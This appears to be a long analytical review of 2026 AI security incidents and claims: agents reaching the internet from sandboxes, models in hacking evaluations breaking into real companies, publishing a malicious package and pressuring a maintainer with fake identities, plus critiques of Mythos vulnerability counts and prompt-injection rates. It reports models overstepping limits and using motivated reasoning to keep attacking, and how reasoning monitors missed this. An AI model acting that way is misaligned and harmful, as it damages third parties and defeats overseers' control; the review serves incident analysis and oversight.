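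The benefit of pausing is clearer for July 19. Pausing the runs 30 minutes after the alert, at 12:33, would have stopped the agents about two hours before they read OpenAI's secrets.

In September, OpenAI gave employees a formal way to flag suspected model misbehaviour for review by its safety and alignment teams, Fried and Sabin report. The late-May team could have taken what it had seen to this review, had it existed then. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex ones take longer. Employees who believe OpenAI should disclose an incident can also appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled. That appeal concerns publication, though, and a responder who wants to stop a run needs a much faster one.

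*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported on September 26 that an agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox. The 2.5-hour response missed OpenAI's August targets, which allow about an hour, with 30 minutes to notify staff and 30 for them to decide. It was still a great improvement on June and July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. This was apparently the same incident. In July, OpenAI had resumed its cyber evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server.

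Restarts may also become harder to approve. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk. These guidelines concern training, so they might not have covered the restart of ExploitGym, which was an evaluation.

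*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported on October 23 that OpenAI would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. This rule is clearer than the earlier permissions, which let some runs browse but not others. But many of the runs that got online in May and June did so without permission, so the new rule will work only if network controls enforce it.

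By November, OpenAI had also built a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models stop too. The 35 seconds start only once somebody has decided to act, so the system would have made no difference on June 27. It would have been more useful in late July, when OpenAI took until July 23 to shut down the known jobs involving the model family behind the breach, and then found another version still running on July 29.

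## What happened when labs relied on an outside security firm?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used an outside firm, Irregular, to test their models' hacking ability, and all four have disclosed that models broke into real organisations during its tests. Neither Irregular nor the labs noticed the break-ins until Anthropic searched its old transcripts in July 2026. Anthropic published its findings within a week, but it misjudged why its models had attacked and corrected this in September.

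### The tests

Irregular builds simulated company networks where labs can test, before releasing a model, how useful it would be to an attacker. Its August post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes running thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag.

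In one of the most elaborate scenarios, the model helped a malicious employee steal data from a company's database. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name, but a real website happened to have the same name. The instructions included the internal addresses of the simulated targets, but the test environment was also connected to the internet, and in a few runs models attacked the real website.

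OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that one of its models had broken into a company's site by exploiting a basic flaw, then used credentials it found to operate the site. Meta confirmed the next day that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company during a test by Irregular. Google made a similar disclosure on September 18. Willison (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that Google's Gemini model got into three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and using credentials from a public repository in the other two.

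Anthropic's models were involved in the widest range of incidents. Besides attacking the website with the unlucky name, they caused two incidents in other scenarios. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In the other, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

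### Who was supposed to keep the tests sealed?

None of the companies has published a contract or setup document that assigns this duty. Irregular built the test environments, and Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

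Irregular wrote that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but also argued that controlled access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet. Perhaps Irregular configured some tests with internet access and Anthropic assumed that none had it. Irregular plans to document each test's set-up with its customers to prevent "future misunderstandings", which fits this explanation.

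It is also unclear who was supposed to monitor the tests. Anthropic wrote that real-time monitoring would have helped and that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Each may have relied on the other to do so.

As a result, the break-ins went unnoticed for months. The oldest known case dates from January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. Google's three breaches happened in May, and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of them at the end of July. Neither of the two victim organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had detected the activity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that none of the targeted companies had detected it, but Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

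After OpenAI admitted on July 21 to the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic decided to check its own records. It started on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by July 24. Irregular, the security firm, learned of the problem on July 27 from Anthropic, a customer that had been reading transcripts, and notified OpenAI on July 29.

Anthropic's usual practice of sampling transcripts had little chance of finding these cases, since its July search found just six bad runs among 141,006. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six:

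1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06

Anthropic would have needed to review about a third of the transcripts for a 90% chance. A network rule that blocks or reports every outbound connection avoids this problem because it covers every run.

### Anthropic's July account

The July 30 account gave the number of runs searched, the number of incidents and the dates when Anthropic acted, and it described the damage in each case. Anthropic admitted faults on its side and said it would plan its fixes as if it alone were responsible, which it called a blameless approach.

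Anthropic's explanation of the models' conduct was weaker. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic argued that the models had attacked real systems because they mistakenly believed everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

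Some evidence in the same account pointed the other way. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed the year 2026, which was correct. Opus 4.7, the model that attacked the website, recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real and carried on each time. Anthropic reported these facts and warned against drawing firm conclusions from three cases, but still treated the models' stated beliefs as their actual beliefs.

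### The September correction

On September 9, Anthropic published a reassessment that changed both the number of incidents and the explanation for them. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them while assembling records for METR, which had agreed to review the incidents. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January.

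Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This search provides much stronger evidence than the July one, though it still depends on a model to recognise misconduct by other models.

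The reassessment also changed Anthropic's account of the damage. In July, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows. A diagram in the September post shows that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims in its explanation "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blamed two alignment failures. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

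### How Anthropic tested what Claude believed

Anthropic used four methods to examine the Mythos 5 case. It first reread the model's written reasoning more closely. The reasoning described most of the incoming evidence as part of a simulation, and clearly treated it as real in only about 1% of cases. Anthropic then showed the same pieces of evidence, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the run. These copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the real internet, but failed to do so during its task.

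In the second method, Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers mentioned that possibility. By the time it published, the figure was near zero, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown. Answers mentioned possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic did not consider this a large effect, and it found that question wording influenced the answers throughout.

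The third method, resampling, tested the July explanation most directly. Researchers restarted the model from a chosen point, changed the evidence it saw and observed what it did next. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the internet was fake, better evidence that the internet was real should have made the model hold back. When researchers added such evidence just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs, the same as before.

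The July explanation was partly right, because the model's belief did matter in one condition. When the researchers added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model responded to this explicit statement, but it ignored evidence that would have made a careful person stop and check.

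The fourth method was interpretability, an attempt to read a model's internal state directly. The results were weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure than it sounded. Interpretability tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic trusts them less than the model's written reasoning. Anthropic also relied heavily on models to classify the results of all these experiments and could not check every classification by hand.

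The research model stopped its attack in the real incident, but that may have been luck. When Anthropic resampled by restarting the model from points in its own transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. Reading the original transcript alone could not have revealed this.

### Two mistakes, two kinds of expertise

A good incident responder would probably not have taken Claude's word for what it believed, but scepticism alone would not have shown whether Claude's account was true. A network log can show that a package left the test environment, but not whether the model would have sent it if it had believed something else. Finding that out takes people who can rerun the model with one fact changed, which investigators cannot do with a human suspect, and who know that a small change in a question may change the model's answer.

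Security knowledge matters more for the other July mistake, the missed transcripts. Anthropic searched the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but it was wrong about which runs those were. An investigator starting from network records would have found every test machine that had connected to an outside address, regardless of what anyone believed about the set-up. This would have worked only if Irregular or Anthropic had kept those records.

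Labs also need to combine the two kinds of expertise when they design their defences. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real, the same mistake Anthropic had made in July. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

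One remedy from July now looks doubtful for the same reason. Anthropic had written that Claude probably would not have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. In September it inserted such a reminder near the points where Mythos 5 took harmful actions. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A rule at the start of a task might work better than one added in the middle of an attack. But these runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and an instruction that loses much of its effect within three turns can't replace closing the internet connection.

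### Irregular's post-mortem and its critics

At first, Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on August 7 that a spokesperson cited the continuing investigation, described the known cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", and stressed that no model had escaped a sandbox.

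The post-mortem that followed later in August did not satisfy security specialists. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes three of them. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, gave the most detailed criticism.

Woodward first complained that Irregular never said how many incidents there had been, instead using words such as "several" and "a handful". Irregular argued that the later disclosures concerned the same underlying issue, from a single scenario, and were "not materially separate incidents". Woodward replied that several incidents with a shared root cause are still several incidents. Anthropic's account supports him, because each of its three July incidents came from a different scenario. In its post, Irregular examined only the incident involving the real website. It did not mention the malicious package or the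 scan of 9,000 targets, although Anthropic had found both in Irregular's tests.

Woodward also found that Irregular had given three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, the real domain not being widely known, and the fact that new domains can appear after a test is designed. Woodward argued that only one of these could be the actual cause. But the first two are compatible, since a reviewer can easily overlook an obscure website. Obscurity is still a poor excuse, because looking up a little-known name in the domain registry is as easy as looking up a famous one. Irregular could also have registered the name itself or used an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own it. With a reserved ending, however, a model might recognise the target as fictional.

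None of the three explains why the test environment was connected to the internet. Without that connection, the choice of name would have done no harm.

Finally, Woodward objected that the post gave no dates, named no one responsible for the remedies, and made no claims that an outside reader could disprove. For example, Irregular wrote that it had "no evidence" that a customer's systems had been breached. Its customers are the AI labs, so this statement doesn't cover the companies that the models attacked.

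Irregular said it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment until September. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google's case involved the same issue as the other labs' cases. Unless Irregular had a reason not to count Google as relevant, its statement was wrong.

Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, called the post "full of excuses". Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, objected to Irregular's argument that suitable monitoring tools do not yet exist. He said the lack of tools seemed like a problem to solve before selling a testing service.

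Irregular has a reasonable defence, because nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack, so ordinary security tools raise alarms constantly. The break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of turns. This explains well why transcripts are hard to monitor, but it explains less well why nobody noticed the network traffic. In a test that is supposed to have no internet access, any connection to an outside address is a fault, and software can detect it without judging whether the model's behaviour is suspicious.

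Some of the criticism was also unfair. The Record suggested that Irregular contradicted itself by calling manual review insufficient and then promising more of it, but Irregular had called it insufficient "though still necessary". The Record also reported that Irregular did not say whether it had notified the affected third parties, but Irregular's post says it made sure they were notified. The firm may also have had to protect its customers' confidentiality. Google had decided that its breaches did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. Irregular could hardly have announced those breaches on Google's behalf, though it could have given a total without naming anyone.

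Irregular's view of the models deserves more scepticism than it received. The firm wrote that the models "believed" they were in simulated environments, and that the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model's behaviour. Anthropic made a similar claim about belief in July and withdrew it in September. Opus 4.7, which attacked the website in this scenario, had recognised that its target was real. Irregular specialises in attacks on computer systems, yet it made the same mistake about the model as Anthropic, which built it.

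### The UK institute's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had a similar failure in the same month. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs by seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

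The institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. This gives some support to Irregular's argument that realistic tests sometimes need access. But Willison was surprised that the institute had run such agents without any network restrictions. The institute says it already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, which makes their absence here harder to defend.

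The institute noticed its problem much sooner than Irregular or the labs noticed theirs. The activity began on July 25, and on July 28 the security team's monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, the institute terminated every run and isolated the machines. Luck played some part, because Tor traffic stands out, and a model using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. Still, general network monitoring worked despite all the simulated attacks, and somebody was there to act on the alert.

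The institute openly acknowledged its own mistakes. It had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to infer that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task.

The institute was also more careful than Anthropic about the model's state of mind. Five days after Anthropic attributed its incidents to a false belief, the institute wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. It described its analysis as mixed and unfinished, so it didn't have to retract anything when better evidence arrived.

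Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) provided that evidence in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They started from the summary the model had written of its earlier work. Long-running agents depend on such summaries when their working memory fills up. In this one, the model had called real people "personas", so it carried its mistake into everything it did afterwards. The researchers replaced the misleading words and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then restarted the model with simulated tools.

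With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it prepared or carried out a harmful action in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, that number fell to 3 of 25.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", which is close to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for the maintainer being simulated, and found none for the maintainer being real. Honest confusion would probably have produced errors in both directions. Anthropic's September findings came from different incidents, but Anthropic also studied the institute's case and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day in October as the institute's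 follow-up. The two organisations shared transcripts and findings for that work, so their conclusions about this case are not fully independent.

The researchers also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Anthropic's later Opus 5 in 1%. The improvement in Anthropic's newer models may be smaller than it looks, because they were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the drop comes from better conduct and how much from being better at recognising tests.

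### The four accounts compared

The table scores Anthropic's July and September accounts together, and does the same for the UK institute's August and October accounts. For Meta, it scores the spokesperson's statement quoted in the press on August 5, not the separate post Meta published on its research site that month.

| | Anthropic | Meta | Irregular | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Good for the search and the notifications; mostly only months for the break-ins | None | None | Good: start, detection and containment |
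| Number and extent | Good after September: four incidents in seven runs | Partial: one model, one company | Poor: no total, and one scenario examined | Good: 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Affected parties | Notified, but not named | One unnamed company | Notified, but neither named nor counted | GitHub named; individuals not named |
| Root cause | Partial: an open connection after a "misunderstanding" | Partial: blames Irregular's configuration | Poor: explains the name but not the connection | Good: several causes, including its own decisions |
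| Evidence against other causes | Good after September: experiments on the models' beliefs | None | None | Good after October: similar experiments |
| Indicators of compromise | Given privately to the package registry | None | None | Worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left |
| Confidence levels | Too confident in July; limits of each method stated in September | None | None, beyond saying that its audit continues | Good: uncertainty stated from the start |
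| Remedies with owners | Many remedies; no named owners | None | Several remedies; no owners or dates | Three main changes in August; progress described in October |
| Refutable claims | Good: search totals and one published transcript | Few | Few; Google's disclosure cast doubt on one | Good: exact counts, and a named company that could contradict it |

Anthropic would have scored lower on July 30, when its count was too low and it based its explanation on the models' own statements. It improved its account largely by assembling records for an outside reviewer and by running experiments that require a developer's level of access to the model. Irregular could have matched the institute on several rows without that access, because its own records should have included the number of incidents, the dates and the reason the connection was open.

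## When do claims about AI hacking ability go beyond the evidence?

An AI lab can report a test result accurately and still conclude too much from it. A model that solves 87% of the tasks in a hacking test may be unable to break into most real systems, and a list of 38,000 suspected flaws may contain far fewer real ones. Critics make the opposite mistake by treating one weak result, or slow repairs, as proof that a model can't do much. Both mistakes appeared in the 2026 argument over Mythos, a model that Anthropic, its developer, considered unusually good at hacking.

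### How accurate results become overclaims

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) lists ten common pitfalls in research that applies machine learning to security. Each of the 30 papers it covers, all from leading security conferences, has at least three of them. Several of these pitfalls also appear in claims about AI hacking.

Claims about AI hacking ability can go beyond the evidence when they lack a proper comparison. If a model finds 50 flaws in a program, readers need to know how many an older model or an ordinary scanner would have found with the same time and money. Otherwise, the count may be high mostly because the program has many flaws that are easy to find.

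Claims can also go beyond the evidence when the AI is tested only in the laboratory. Hacking tests often leave out active defenders, monitoring and recent patches. Le describes technically careful security experiments whose results did not hold outside the benchmark used.

A model can also get a test's answers from its training data or the internet. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers, but a model may only need to search the web for a published solution, in which case its score partly measures how well it searches.

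Arp and colleagues also warn against ignoring base rates. In an invented example, a program has 100,000 functions, 50 of them flawed. A scanner that catches 99% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones will produce about 50 correct warnings and 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 5% of its warnings will be right, although its makers could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy.

Counting flaws has two further problems. A program that crashes on strange input has a bug, but to exploit it an attacker also needs to control what the program does next and get past the machine's other defences. A flaw's severity also depends on who can reach it. A memory error in a tool that only an administrator can run is much less urgent than the same error in a public web server, and a model given only the source code may lack the information to distinguish the two.

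### Two papers that claimed too much

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that some organisations have not yet patched. The researchers gave descriptions of 15 such flaws to an agent based on GPT-4, and it exploited 13 of them (87%). The other models and the two standard scanners they tried exploited none. Without the descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited only one.

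Chris Rohlf, a security engineer, replied that working attacks on many of these flaws were already online, often only a few lines long. Because the agent could search the web, it might have found and adapted them. Readers could not easily check this because the researchers had withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the 11 flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended, but the agent could still have found attacks on those by searching the web.

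The researchers had reported the one-in-15 result in their abstract. The overclaim came mostly from how readers understood "autonomously", since the experiment did not separate working out an attack from finding one. The choice of flaws also mattered. In 2025 a team that included Daniel Kang, one of the researchers, built a harder test, CVE-Bench, from 40 critical flaws in web applications, and the best agents exploited at most 13% of them.

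The other paper had a more basic fault. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025), a working paper by Michael Siegel and colleagues from MIT's business school and the company Safe Security, attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks in 2024 to criminals who used AI. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's espionage report, objected that the paper named most major ransomware groups as AI users without evidence, and even included Emotet, a malicious program from years before. MIT took the paper down. Siegel said the team was revising it, and that its main points were that AI use in ransomware was rising and should be measured.

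Even if the list of groups had been correct, the 80% figure would not have measured AI's role in the attacks. If ten groups each carried out 100 attacks, and eight of them used AI in just one attack each, 80% of the attacks would come from groups that use AI, but only 0.8% would involve AI.

### Anthropic's claims for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 along with Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects early access to the model to find flaws in their software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in the launch announcement that it had identified "thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities".

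Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, reports finding no count of newly discovered flaws, no breakdown by severity and no rate of false reports in the 244-page document Anthropic had published about the model. In April, VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, found 40 entries crediting Anthropic's researchers in the public catalogue of flaws, known as CVEs. Only one explicitly mentioned Glasswing. A low count was to be expected so early, because Anthropic gives software maintainers time to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

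There was better evidence that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability worried Anthropic more than the model's ability to find flaws, because the model could combine several partial exploits into a complete attack. Anthropic reports that the model built one exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The affected software, wolfSSL, now has a patch.

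The UK AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview. In results republished by OODA Loop, it called the model a step up from earlier leading models and said it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take a professional days. Epoch AI, a research organisation, collected the opinions of companies in Project Glasswing. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, though the model had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. This claim also covered OpenAI's models, so it is poor evidence that Mythos was unique. Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest, because it sells security products.

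Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), writing that Mythos's supposed superiority at finding flaws was "just not true". That is too strong if he was comparing Mythos with all earlier models, given the British institute's results, but easier to defend if he meant other models available by June. He also found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

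### What curl's maintainers found

Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, gave the most detailed response from a maintainer. In May, someone with access to Mythos scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him the results, which listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, reports that curl's security team spent several hours on the five and found only one security flaw, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and one was an ordinary bug.

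Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing, because he saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had. Those tools, chiefly from Aisle, Zeropath and OpenAI, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Anthropic's launch claims lacked this kind of comparison. Stenberg acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because the earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs. He also praised the report's descriptions of about 20 other bugs, and wrote that AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than traditional ones.

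A second batch arrived on November 5, after curl had joined OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects that ask for it. The automated email listed 45 findings as security vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers judged that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were bugs but not vulnerabilities, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. Following the advice in that last report would have introduced the flaw it described.

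Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified real problems, but only 5 (11%) identified real vulnerabilities, so someone could praise or criticize the scanner by quoting just one of these figures. Stenberg accepts both, calling the reports high in quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". The curl team had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the other 36 problems, which were classed as bugs, might have qualified a year earlier. That change probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because only about 43% of all the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 turned out to be just bugs, compared with 80% of this batch.

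Anthropic has acknowledged that its severity ratings are a weak point. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German site that runs its own AI scanning service, reports that some maintainers told Anthropic its ratings were too high. It also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. The gap across all findings could be larger, because maintainers usually record a severity only when they publish an advisory, and they may not do so for trivial bugs.

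### What the count of 217 fixed flaws measures

In May, Anthropic began publishing figures on a dashboard, which addressed much of the early criticism. It also publishes a ledger of individual findings. Each entry starts as a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the full text of the finding. When Anthropic later releases the text, anybody can recalculate the hash to check that the text hasn't changed since Anthropic published the hash, but this can't show that the flaw was real or serious.

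The table gives the main figures for November 2 from the dashboard, Anthropic (2026), with definitions from Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

| | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | Mainly findings that looked critical or high in severity |
| Judged real | 6,009 | Also flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix |
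| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, which may include false alarms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Any reply from a maintainer, whether or not the maintainer agreed |
| Patched | 629 | Fixes released after the report |

The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. Readers can't apply this rate to the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic gave priority to the findings that looked most serious. The rate is also weak evidence about the 63% of reports that went directly to maintainers.

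VulnCheck used the ledger instead of the dashboard. Of the 7,349 findings listed there on November 2, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the company, counted 217 marked as fixed, 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, and 193 not yet reported. The rest were duplicates or withdrawn. About 4% of the reported flaws therefore had a fix:

217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4.3%

The 4.3% rate depends on how quickly maintainers work and how recently they received the reports, as well as on whether the reports are correct. It would be the same whether all 4,866 open reports were correct or all were wrong, so we can't conclude from it that most of the other 96% were false alarms.

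Many of these reports were new. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 2,096 in the same category in early September, so more than half of the 4,866 entered it within the following two months. Maintainers were also overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to design patches, according to an article on longform.social. In October, curl began sending reports of low and medium severity to its public bug tracker because all its key maintainers felt strained and overloaded, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026). KIberblick's own service had reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, an average of eight each, and maintainers had fixed 80% of them. KIberblick credits its careful checking, but a project can also deal with eight reports much sooner than with hundreds.

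The count of 217 is probably too low as well. Anthropic's total was 629, or 12% of the reports, and it includes fixes by maintainers who never replied. VulnCheck itself had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, in May, when Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list about the new figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November, the number of reports had tripled and the share with patches had doubled, so the repairs had not stalled.

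Garrity also misread the duplicates, which rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. He thought they showed that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of its own findings. The duplicates are still a problem, because Anthropic had counted some bugs twice and sent maintainers redundant reports. It corrected the totals in November, so three were lower than in October. Duplicates made up 23% of the ledger, and if they are as common among the 37,966 candidates, about 8,500 candidates are repeats.

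Some news coverage introduced new mistakes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, wrote that the 4,866 reported flaws were almost 13% of the 5,276 valid entries in the ledger. They were actually 92% of those entries and 13% of all candidates.

Garrity's strongest point is about who has to sort the findings. Anthropic admits in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its reviewers could not keep up, and OSS Scanner leaves the sorting to maintainers. The curl reports he also cited are not a good reason to doubt the 94.2% rate, because curl received them three days after the date of the dashboard's figures and no outside firm had checked them first. They do show what maintainers can expect from unchecked reports.

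VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs. This undermines any suggestion that Mythos had uncovered hundreds of flaws that criminals were ready to use. But Glasswing was meant to fix flaws before attackers learned of them, so a low number would also be expected if it had succeeded.

Models could also reduce the backlog by writing patches, but a patch that looks correct can still be wrong. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the 1Password researchers Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 repair six serious and complex flaws. Both models rarely closed every route to a flaw without breaking something else, and some of their patches passed the tests but left the root cause in place. A test of six difficult flaws can't show how often models succeed on routine ones. Stenberg found a few of Anthropic's suggested patches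 almost exactly right, though most of the fixes still needed human work.

Anthropic's launch claim of "thousands" of serious flaws may turn out to have been right. If 51.3% of the 6,009 findings that outside firms confirmed deserve a high or critical rating, the total is about 3,100 before removing duplicates. But many of these findings came after April, and when Anthropic made the claim, it had published nothing that would have let readers estimate this number.

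### Is prompt injection "largely solved"?

Boris Cherny's statement that Anthropic had "largely solved" prompt injection is easier to check because it came with a benchmark result. Attackers with 15 attempts still succeeded 2% of the time against Claude Opus 5. Whether 2% is small depends on how many attempts a real attacker can make.

If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then (1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.98. The attacker reaches even odds after *n* attempts, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.5, so:

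*n* = 15 × ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 515

This is fewer than the average of about 740 attempts per success, because a few unlucky attackers need very many attempts, which raises the average.

Independence is a strong assumption. Perhaps 2% of the benchmark's targets are easy to attack and the other 98% are immune, so further attempts would not help. Anthropic could find out which description is closer by allowing 100 attempts instead of 15. The success rate would rise to about 13% under independence, but stay at 2% if the remaining targets are immune.

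If at least one of the 15 attempts succeeds 2% of the time, an average attempt must succeed between 0.13% (2% ÷ 15) and 2% of the time, whether or not the attempts are independent. If an attacker hid one such average attempt on a web page that 100,000 AI agents read, and those agents were as vulnerable as the model in the benchmark, between about 130 and 2,000 of them would follow the hidden instructions.

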